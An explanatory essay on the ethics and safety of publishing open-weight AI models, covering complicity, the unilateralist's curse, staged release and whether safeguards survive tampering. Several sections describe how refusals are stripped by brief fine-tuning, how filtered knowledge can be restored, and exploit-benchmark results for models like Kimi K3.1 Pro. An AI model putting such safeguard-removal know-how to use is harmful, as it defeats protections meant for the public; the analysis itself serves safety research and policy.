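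*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks scientists to consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits with less risk. The open release is harder to defend if the company could have helped nearly as many people by hosting the model itself, but easier to defend if many users could not have sent their data to an outside host.

Developers with good intentions still have to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the harm. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, explains the doctrine of double effect, which allows some acts even though the agent foresees bad effects. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must outweigh the bad. Publishing a useful model normally meets the first three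 conditions but may not meet the fourth.

In the hospital case, the company deserves little or no blame if it tested the model carefully, found that the model gave criminals almost nothing they didn't already have, and knew of no safer way to provide the same benefits. It deserves a good deal of blame if its own testers warned it about such attacks and it published the model anyway to win customers.

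### Complicity without a shared purpose

The company did not want anyone to attack a hospital, but an accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's aims. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin express this in a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, reproduces:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

*R* is how responsible the accomplice is for their own act, *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the accomplice contributed, and *S* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but bears no blame because *R* is zero. For the company, *S* is zero, which leaves only the first half of the formula.

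Nobody can measure these quantities, but multiplying them shows that a small contribution to a huge harm can score higher than a large contribution to a small one. With invented numbers and *R* set at 1, contributing 0.5 to a harm of size 10 scores 5, while contributing 0.01 to a harm of size 10,000 scores 100. A developer should therefore worry more about slightly helping someone plan a pandemic than about greatly helping spammers. According to the notes, *C* also depends on how close the contribution is to the harm and whether the accomplice can reverse it. An open release is usually far from the harm, which reduces the blame, but it is irreversible, which increases it.

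Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible. Hundreds of employees may work on a model, which strangers then alter and combine with others. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly take part, even if their part made no difference. Gardner disagrees because he thinks help that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt at complicity, although it may still be wrong. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also holds that complicity requires a contributing action.

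Lawson's principle doesn't fit the hospital case well, because the company, the hobbyist and the criminal were not acting together. It fits better inside the company, where an engineer who helps publish a model she believes is too dangerous can't excuse herself by saying a colleague would have done the work.

Blaming developers does not make the criminal less to blame, though people sometimes resist doing so because they think it does. When several people's wrongful acts combine to cause a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it.

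### A duty to publish or a duty to withhold?

Some developers may feel that governments or the police should judge how people will use a model. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses the term "scientific isolationism" for a similar view among scientists, that they may decide what to study and publish without morally assessing the likely uses of the knowledge. This view is more plausible when somebody else can prevent the harm after publication, which is very difficult with open weights.

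Other writers on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, assign scientists more duties. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* quotes a list that includes not publishing sensitive information, limiting access to dangerous materials and reporting worrying activities. In biology, information and materials are usually separate, because someone who reads about a virus still has to make it. Model weights are information that people can copy freely, but they can also be run directly on a computer, so the duties about information and the duties about materials both apply to them.

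Hibbard thought that the designers of superhuman AI had a duty to publish their designs. He pointed out that in any complex society, experts act as agents for other people, as politicians do for voters and executives for shareholders. Superhuman AI would affect humanity more than any earlier technology, so its designers, and the people who control the money and computers behind them, represent everyone's interests "whether they like it or not". Agents owe transparency to the people they represent, and Hibbard feared that secrecy would hide corruption, so he wanted the designs to be open source.

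He admitted that neither the law nor public opinion recognised AI designers as humanity's agents, and argued that both should change. The claim that designers are humanity's agents is doubtful as a description, but makes more sense as a proposal about how society should treat people with this much power. A person whose work affects others owes them care, but an agent normally accepts the role, and the people represented can usually replace the agent.

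Even if developers are humanity's agents, they are not necessarily obliged to publish everything. An agent has to serve the interests of those it represents, and that sometimes means keeping secrets, as a lawyer does with a client's file or a defence minister does with troop positions. If publishing a model would help a few people to kill many others, a faithful agent of humanity would withhold it. Unlike an ordinary client, humanity includes criminals, so nobody can tell a secret to all of humanity without telling them too.

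Hibbard could reply that we should distrust any agent who decides alone what is too dangerous to reveal. But he defined transparency as making an agent's decisions and circumstances known to the people it represents, and a developer can do this without releasing the weights. It could announce that the model exists, publish the test results and the reasons for withholding it, disclose who profits, and let inspectors whom the public trusts examine the model. This would not give everyone a chance to search the design for errors, as Hibbard wanted, but it would make corruption much harder to hide.

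### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that sincerely tries to serve humanity can still misjudge a release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that the danger grows when many developers can each decide alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not, and one person who saw no danger was enough. The rabbits spread and ruined large areas of farmland.

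Their model applies easily to AI. Let *V* be the true value of a release to the world, which nobody knows. Each of *N* developers makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose that *V* is −1, so the release would do more harm than good, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will publish only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 1 − 0.84^*N*:

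| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The most optimistic developer in the model makes the decision for everyone, which is a problem even though no developer is greedy or careless and their estimates are right on average. Özcan and colleagues describe the same weakness in the real world, where one company can publish an AI model after very little evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

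The figures hold only if developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. Commercial pressure may have the opposite effect, since a company that expects to gain from a release has a reason to overestimate its value.

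Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do so. The simplest is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Developers who can't talk to each other can correct for the curse separately. Each assumes that it is the most optimistic of the group and estimates the release's probable value on that basis. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true values of initiatives and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four developers followed this rule, the chance that at least one would publish a model worth −1 would fall from about 50% to 9%.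 The rule would also stop a few good releases, since at least one of the four would publish a model worth +1 about 94% of the time, compared with almost always if they ignored the curse.

The third approach is for developers to keep their own opinions but defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. If five developers voted, a majority would approve the release worth −1 only about 3% of the time. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to predict the result. There is a precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They kept to the pause until participants in a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

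It isn't obvious who should vote on an AI release. If only organisations able to publish the model vote, this excludes those that stopped building one because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone who would suffer if it went wrong. National laws do not fully solve the problem, because a developer can publish from the most permissive country.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. Suppose five organisations each own part of a model and all must consent before anyone can publish it. If the true value of publication is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

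Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped by counteracting this.

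Whether the curse is a serious problem for open AI therefore depends on what else discourages developers from releasing their models. A company that earns its money from a closed model already has a strong reason not to publish the weights. A company that gives away its weights to attract users has little to restrain it, so it should take the argument more seriously. Ellsberg's case also differs because he gave the public information about its own government, whereas a developer that publishes weights also gives strangers a tool they can use.

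### The cost of withholding

A developer that withholds a model is also responsible for the consequences of that choice. Goertzel made this argument in his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea, writing that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since advanced AGI could help cure diseases and extend life.

Courts usually distinguish failing to save someone from killing them, but they make exceptions for people who have a special relationship to the victim, have undertaken to help, or created the danger. If Hibbard is right that developers are humanity's agents, they have such a relationship, and Goertzel's grandmother has a claim on them. Anyone who uses the agency argument to demand openness has to accept this claim as well.

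Delay can still be justified despite Goertzel's argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would save 1,000 lives a month once published but has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected death toll from the attack is 10,000, and a three-month delay would mean 3,000 lives not saved. If the developer can halve the risk in that time, the delay prevents 5,000 expected deaths and is worthwhile. If it can reduce the risk by only a tenth, the delay prevents 1,000, fewer than the 3,000 lost by waiting. A developer that delays a release therefore needs a plan for reducing the risk in that time.

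Goertzel was also defending the development of AGI, which is different from publishing it. A company can keep a model's weights private and still let medical researchers use the model on the company's computers. If it does, people lose only the benefits that hosted access can't provide. Those benefits may be large for a hospital that can't send out its records, or for people in a country the company doesn't serve, but they are much smaller than the whole value of the model.

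### Dividing the duties

After an open release, no single organisation can do everything that the developer of a closed model can. It makes sense to assign each duty to whoever has the knowledge and control to carry it out.

| Who | What they know or control | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Everything about the model until its release, and little afterwards | Test the model with its safeguards removed, take out dangerous skills or withhold the weights, and tell others about the remaining risks |
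| Fine-tuner | What they changed, and whether to share it | Test the model again, say what changed, and not publish dangerous versions without safeguards |
| Hosting platform | What people upload and, if it also runs models, how they use them | Require proper documentation, respond to reports, remove dangerous files and ban abusive customers |
| Deployer (a business or public body that puts the model to work) | The purpose of the product and the people it affects | Check that the model suits the task, add filters and watch for failures |
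| User | Their own intentions | Not use the model to harm people, and check its advice when mistakes would be serious |

The hobbyist in the hospital case deserves more blame than a careful developer would. The company built a useful model with a safeguard, which the hobbyist removed before offering the result to everyone. Removing refusals is not always wrong, because people who investigate cyberattacks may need a model that will examine malicious software. However, the hobbyist could have made a version for that purpose without giving it to the public.

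Fine-tuners and deployers can meet their responsibilities only if developers tell them the risks, and developers seem to have little incentive to do so. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 7,902 projects on Hugging Face and found that the top performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable in documenting risks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the site's 500 most-downloaded models and found essentially no relationship between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its developer had documented risks.

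Platforms are well placed to act because so many people get their models from them, but knowing what to remove is hard. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that an AI system can "contain" content and also be an open-ended tool. Although a platform can look at an illegal picture and delete it, it can't tell from a file of weights what somebody will do with the model.

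*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors should bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. This seems fair for companies that profit from distributing a model and have the staff to check it. But the paper also warns that closing access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. If the rules for large platforms become too strict, people may exchange altered models on sites that don't check them.

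### What a licence can do

Some developers use the licence to try to make their users share these duties. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* describes Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which restrict what people may do with a model. Other developers publish a separate acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 models had a use policy in their documentation or licence, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences.

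A developer's usage policy can conflict with its licence, because an open-source licence has to allow use for any purpose. The popular Apache 2.0 licence gives users broad rights without further conditions, so it may override a developer's separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it publishes most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in the documentation that Chae and colleagues examined. American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a user had no real notice of. Even when a restriction is valid, the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

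Restrictions also get lost as people alter models and pass them on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They traced 133,812 descendants, such as fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses. The share of descendants still visibly showing a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps from the original model, so roughly 59% would show one after one step and 20% after three. By the seventh step, the public record was too incomplete or unclear to judge more than 90% of the descendants.

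Not all of these people necessarily broke the rules. A restriction may still apply legally even if nobody has copied it into the documentation. But a business that wants to obey the original terms may be unable to find out what they are. Xu and colleagues found that having platforms copy missing licences from parent models to their descendants would help only a little, because some families of models have no clear licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked better in their simulations, even with moderate enforcement.

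A clear licence can show honest users what the developer considers unacceptable, give a platform grounds for removing an altered model, and support a claim against an identifiable company. It won't stop the criminal who attacked the hospital, and it doesn't clear the developer of blame, because a company that forbids cyberattacks in its licence has shown that it foresaw them.

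## Can an open system be built so that it stays safe after release?

Developers can make an open system harder to misuse, but nobody knows how to build one that stays safe when a determined person tries to change it. Early proposals relied on giving an AGI good values. Newer methods are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or make its safeguards harder to remove. These methods work better against accidents and unskilled users than against people with expertise and time.

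### Nine proposals for a Friendly open AGI

Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone could guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They took most of their examples from OpenCog and made nine proposals:

1. Build an AGI that can learn ethics in several ways and combine them.
2. Teach it ethics through plenty of interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
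3. Give it stable goals, arranged in a hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", the whole network of people, computers and information on the internet.
6. Help people with opposing views to reach real agreement on values, which could then guide the AGI's goals.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another.
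8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Start serious development early, because the same ideas will produce AGI faster once computers and programming tools improve, and ethical theory may then fall behind.

The first four are about the system's design, so a developer could build them in before publishing it. In an open project, they also have to work after a stranger has copied the system and can edit any part of it.

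### Could a stranger undo these designs?

The first proposal starts from the idea that human ethics draws on several mental abilities. Goertzel and Pitt matched six kinds of memory with six kinds of ethical understanding, and suggested how OpenCog might acquire each.

| Memory | What it adds to ethics | How OpenCog might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar earlier ones | A teacher comments on its choices in ethical scenarios |
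| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what someone else feels | Signs of another person's emotion draw its attention to that emotion |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Programmers supply ethical knowledge, or the system extracts it from its lessons |
| Procedural (skills) | Doing the right thing by habit | It builds new behaviour from what it did in similar scenarios |
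| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | It remembers which knowledge it used and how far this served its goals |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing its own aims, such as judging when the end justifies the means | It holds some goals as explicit statements and others as habits |

They thought an ethically mature mind should balance all six. Spreading ethics across them also gives some protection against damage. For example, attentional memories fade slowly, so an AGI that had learned to behave well might resist having part of its knowledge replaced with something unethical. Its habits would also remain if a careless programmer deleted its written rules.

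This does little to stop someone who has a complete copy and wants a different system, because that person can erase all six memories and start again. The release may not even include the protection. OpenCog published source code, but an AGI's ethical education would be in the data it accumulated while people taught it, so a developer that published only the code would be releasing an untaught system.

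Under the second proposal, teachers should begin that education with everyday situations and introduce principles later, because an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers will gain little from abstract lessons about justice. They should visibly follow their own rules, choose problems that matter in the AGI's life, and explain their praise and criticism. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog's game characters in a shared virtual world, where the AGI could also watch how other characters were treated.

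But if an AGI can learn from a teacher, a stranger can also teach it something else. OpenCog's goals would at first lead it to seek its teacher's approval, so it would try to please a criminal who took over the teaching. An AGI with settled values might resist, as many adults would, but the criminal could use an earlier copy that had not yet formed them.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI's goals to work differently from people's. People drop their goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about what they want. An AGI would instead have one or more explicit "top goals", derive subgoals from them, and spend much of its time pursuing them. One top goal would be to understand the others better, so that the AGI could balance them when they conflict.

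A critic could argue for copying the human brain because it is at least known to support moderately ethical behaviour, which is not known of any new design. Goertzel and Pitt answered that people with unchecked power often abuse it, and that nobody can predict how a human-like mind would behave with far greater intelligence. They also said that human empathy partly depends on having a body and having been a baby, so a human-like mind in a robot would already be something new. These are fair reasons to doubt that copying humans is safe, but they do not show that explicit goals are safer. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that an AGI might not pursue the goals its designers wrote down. They had not chosen the goals in their own experiments, such as maintaining energy and seeking company, to promote friendliness.

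To make a top goal stable, the developers would embed it in a network of related concepts. If someone deleted the goal, the surrounding concepts might still influence the AGI in much the same way, so tampering would take more work. But explicit goals are easy to find, both for an honest inspector who wants to check them and for a stranger who wants to edit them.

Goertzel and Pitt's fourth proposal was that as little self-improvement as possible should happen in isolation. The AGI would have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. They noted that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", which means confining an AGI and limiting its contact with the world. They also accepted that consultation would slow self-improvement. This is a weakness in an open project, because a group in a hurry can gain speed by removing the motivation to consult.

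The seventh proposal, for a community of AGIs, has a similar gap. Goertzel and Pitt compared it to the file-sharing network BitTorrent and the currency Bitcoin, which keep working as long as most participants follow the original design. A large network might well restrain a stranger who joins it, but it can't restrain one who runs a copy of the system alone.

Goertzel and Pitt recognized this danger, writing that terrorists might fork an open AGI project (copy the code and develop it separately) and create something terribly destructive. They also imagined two teams working from forks of the same code, with one building Goertzel's "AGI Nanny" while the other rushed to launch a self-improving AGI. None of the four design proposals would stop the second team. Goertzel and Pitt said that nobody could estimate how much their nine methods would improve the odds, and that none of the methods was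 particularly well understood. The methods make most sense as help for people who want their AGI to behave well and are afraid of getting it wrong.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Today's developers mostly train good behaviour into a model's weights instead of designing it into a cognitive architecture, but they have the same problem. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers later teach it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds, but the weights still contain the knowledge it would need to comply.

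Anyone who has the weights therefore needs only a little more training to change the model's responses back, because the model has no new facts to learn. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning defences, including some designed to resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of modified versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

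Refusals are still useful in an open model because they stop misuse by people who don't modify it, and they prevent some accidents. But a developer should not rely on them when deciding whether a model with dangerous knowledge is safe to publish.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. The best-known test of this for open models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained language models on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, and compared the results with those for defences added after training.

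Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this fine-tuning, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere. Casper and colleagues say that the filtered models resisted it for thousands of training steps, each a single update to the weights. The multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Its main drawback was that it also removed many harmless documents.

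This is the most encouraging result so far for open models, although some of the enthusiasm comes from people who helped to produce it. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the research, and O'Brien also co-wrote the 2026 review. The institute adds that Anthropic similarly found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

A model that resists ten times as much fine-tuning may still be easy to retrain. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part may be finding the right material to train on. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon probably cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, while an expert or a government laboratory can. If so, filtering protects best against the people who would gain most from the model's help. But nobody knows how large this obstacle is, and a single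 expert could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

A user may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such documents. A model without this knowledge may be worse at finding them than a model with it, just as human novices are worse than experts at finding answers online. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

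Filtering is also easy to get wrong, because training data comes in many languages and whether a passage is dangerous often depends on its context. Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to say why it did worse than in *Deep Ignorance*, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Larger models may need stricter filters, since they can learn from fewer examples. A model may also be able to work out something dangerous from harmless facts scattered through its training data.

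### Facts, skills and intentions

Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering gives more lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies, such as using toxic language or refusing harmful requests, or for very narrow scientific topics.

The likely explanation is how much someone would have to put back into the model. Restoring a field of biology means supplying a great many separate facts, whereas refusing is a single pattern of behaviour that a few examples can reverse. A narrow topic may also contain many facts, but the model can probably fill in much of the gap from what it knows about neighbouring subjects.

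General skills are difficult to filter because legitimate and harmful uses can require the same knowledge. Someone who writes reliable software has to understand how programs fail, and so does a hacker. A developer could remove every document about breaking into computers from the training data, and the model could still reason well about code. Removing the code as well would take away the ability that most customers want. Casper and colleagues treat the overlap between attacking and defending computers as an open problem.

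Filtering can do even less about bad intentions. It can't change the mind of a criminal who wants to attack a hospital. An AGI with harmful aims would be less dangerous if it knew nothing about pathogens, but it would still have those aims, and if it could do research, it could learn the subject later. Filtering has proved harder for a stranger to undo than training in good behaviour, but it doesn't replace the work of giving an AGI good aims, which is what Goertzel and Pitt were trying to do.

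### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to filter out skill at finding and exploiting software flaws when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial phase, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success.

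The company removed the security material from both phases and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

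Developers rarely publish a comparison like this, with and without a safeguard. The fall of 9.5 percentage points doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the released one gained 47.7, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

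An attacker might make up the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts (since 1 − 0.575³ ≈ 0.81) and the unfiltered one in about 54%. With five attempts per task, the released model would solve about 94%, more than the unfiltered one solved with three. Some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so this calculation probably understates the effect of the removal. Still, someone with their own copy can make as many attempts as their computers allow.

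The removal put K3.1 Pro second to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test and which K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten. An attacker looking for the best open hacking model therefore gains less from this release than from an unfiltered one. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability, but it depends on another developer having already published a better hacking model.

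We can't tell from these scores how well filtering would limit a model's hacking ability if a developer did it from the beginning. Mid-training and reinforcement learning come after pretraining, by which time K3 already had most of its knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the pretraining data. The scores also describe the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't show how much of the 9.5 points someone could recover by fine-tuning it on security material, which is much easier to find than instructions for making a biological weapon. The removal probably also makes the model less useful to people testing their own software, because it is worse at exploiting flaws.

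### Safeguards that resist tampering

A developer that has already trained a model on dangerous material can still try to make it safer. One method, "unlearning", is further training meant to make the model lose particular knowledge. Some researchers also simulate attempts to restore that knowledge and train the model to resist them. Others remove parts of the network, or disrupt the model's internal signals when a dangerous topic comes up.

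The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The defences do much worse when another team tries to break them, partly because researchers usually train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, while an outsider can use any attack that works. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

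O'Brien and colleagues found that some unlearning methods, unlike filtering, stopped a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied. But fine-tuning removed this protection. Casper and colleagues regard building a safeguard that resists both kinds of attack as an unsolved problem.

Another idea is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work. At present, a model trained this way may still give the true answer when someone rephrases the question. The false information can also affect its answers on related subjects, which would be a serious fault in a model that chemists or doctors use.

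Safety training may have limited effect once a model has absorbed dangerous knowledge, because that knowledge is difficult to remove. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance methods for much longer, or during pretraining, and studying models that never learned a subject to see what real ignorance looks like inside a network.

### What remains unsolved

Their paper lists 16 open technical problems in five areas. The table gives a main gap in each.

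| Area | What it could offer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models that never learn dangerous material | Nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn to do from harmless data |
| Training methods | Safeguards that survive fine-tuning | Current ones fail under outside attack or damage the model |
| Tests under tampering | An estimate of the worst that someone could do with the model | There is no standard set of tests, and most research covers only fine-tuning |
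| Staged release | Time to find problems before the weights are public | Methods of partial release are slow, insecure or impractical for large models |
| Tracing models | Knowledge of where a model came from and how people have changed it | Hidden marks are hard to make both unnoticeable and difficult to remove |

In one form of staged release, the developer gives users part of a model and keeps the rest on its own servers. Users can't run the whole model on their own, so the developer can still watch for misuse. But the two parts have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has prepared. Existing systems can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Both methods could help a developer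 learn about a model before a full release, but they offer no protection once the complete weights are public.

Tracing can't prevent misuse either, but it could help people find out what they are using. Researchers can already work out how some models are related from the weights alone. Hosting platforms could use this to identify an altered version of a dangerous model, or to recover licence terms that somebody left out. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints.

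The institute's technical staff considered two techniques especially important for open models: filtering the training data, and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model as well as question it. Such an audit should include fine-tuning the model to make it as dangerous as possible, since somebody may do the same after release. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. A model can do very well on a test of refusals even if somebody could remove the refusals in a few minutes. Casper and colleagues warned that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve their scores.

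## How should a developer decide whether to release?

Nobody can yet build safeguards that reliably survive tampering, so the developer of an open model has to do most of its safety work before publication. It must decide who will get which parts of the model, and when. There are many options between keeping a model secret and giving it to everyone, and a developer that starts cautiously can usually widen access later.

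### Between secrecy and full release

| Option | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's service | They can't study or change the weights, and must send their data to the developer |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Use abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else | The developer decides who gets the best defensive tools |
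| Sandbox | Experiment with the model in a closed environment without taking the weights away | It is costly to run and limits the experiments |
| Download for vetted researchers | Run, study and change the model | One leak makes it public |
| Staged release | Use smaller versions or a hosted version first, and get the full weights later | The early stages may not reveal the dangers of the last one |
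| Delayed release | Nothing until a set date | It helps only if somebody uses the time |
| Weights without data | Run and change the model, but not retrace how the developer made it | It barely limits misuse |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is an example of hosted access for vetted users. It is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

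Özcan and colleagues suggest vetted downloads for models that are too risky to publish but clearly useful to science. They point to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of biomedical data that only approved researchers can use. But every recipient gets a complete copy of the model and could leak it. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem, but someone has to build, fund and monitor it.

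In 2026, developers who publish a model's weights usually withhold the training data. They shouldn't count this as a safety measure, because an attacker needs only the weights. Withholding the data also prevents outsiders from checking what the developers filtered out.

### What a delay can achieve

The best-known staged release is GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, trained from scratch.

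OpenAI had reason to spend nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages, even though the model now looks harmless. It didn't know that in February 2019, and the delay had little downside. Staging by size has two limits, however. A small version may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, so months without incident are weak evidence that the last stage is safe. The developer also controls the schedule only until somebody else builds a comparable model.

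Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by recipient instead of by model size, starting with security partners about two weeks before it published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

The partners could use the time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Two weeks is short for that, since other people then have to install the fixes. Z.ai also spent the time strengthening the model's safeguards, which probably achieved less. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later weakened the model's refusals while preserving its ability to do most of its normal tasks. Z.ai had said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions.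 It can enforce this on its own service, but the published weights contain whatever skill those functions rely on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their best hacking models and have no plan to drop the requirement after two weeks.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed guide to these choices. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models. Concordia AI had already written a general framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but many of its measures work only if the developer can check who the users are, filter their requests and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues keep the same six stages and replace the measures that fail once the weights are public.

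The developer begins by identifying the risks that openness adds, which Tse and colleagues divide into misuse and accidents. Misuse includes stripping out safeguards and producing unlabeled fake material. Accidents include well-meaning users damaging a model's safety training, and flaws spreading because many products depend on the same few models.

Next, the developer sets thresholds. The general framework has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. To decide how close an open model may come to them, the developer considers four dimensions:

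| Dimension | What the developer asks | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where, and under what rules, will people run the model? | Anyone can run it anywhere, including in critical systems that the developer never hears about |
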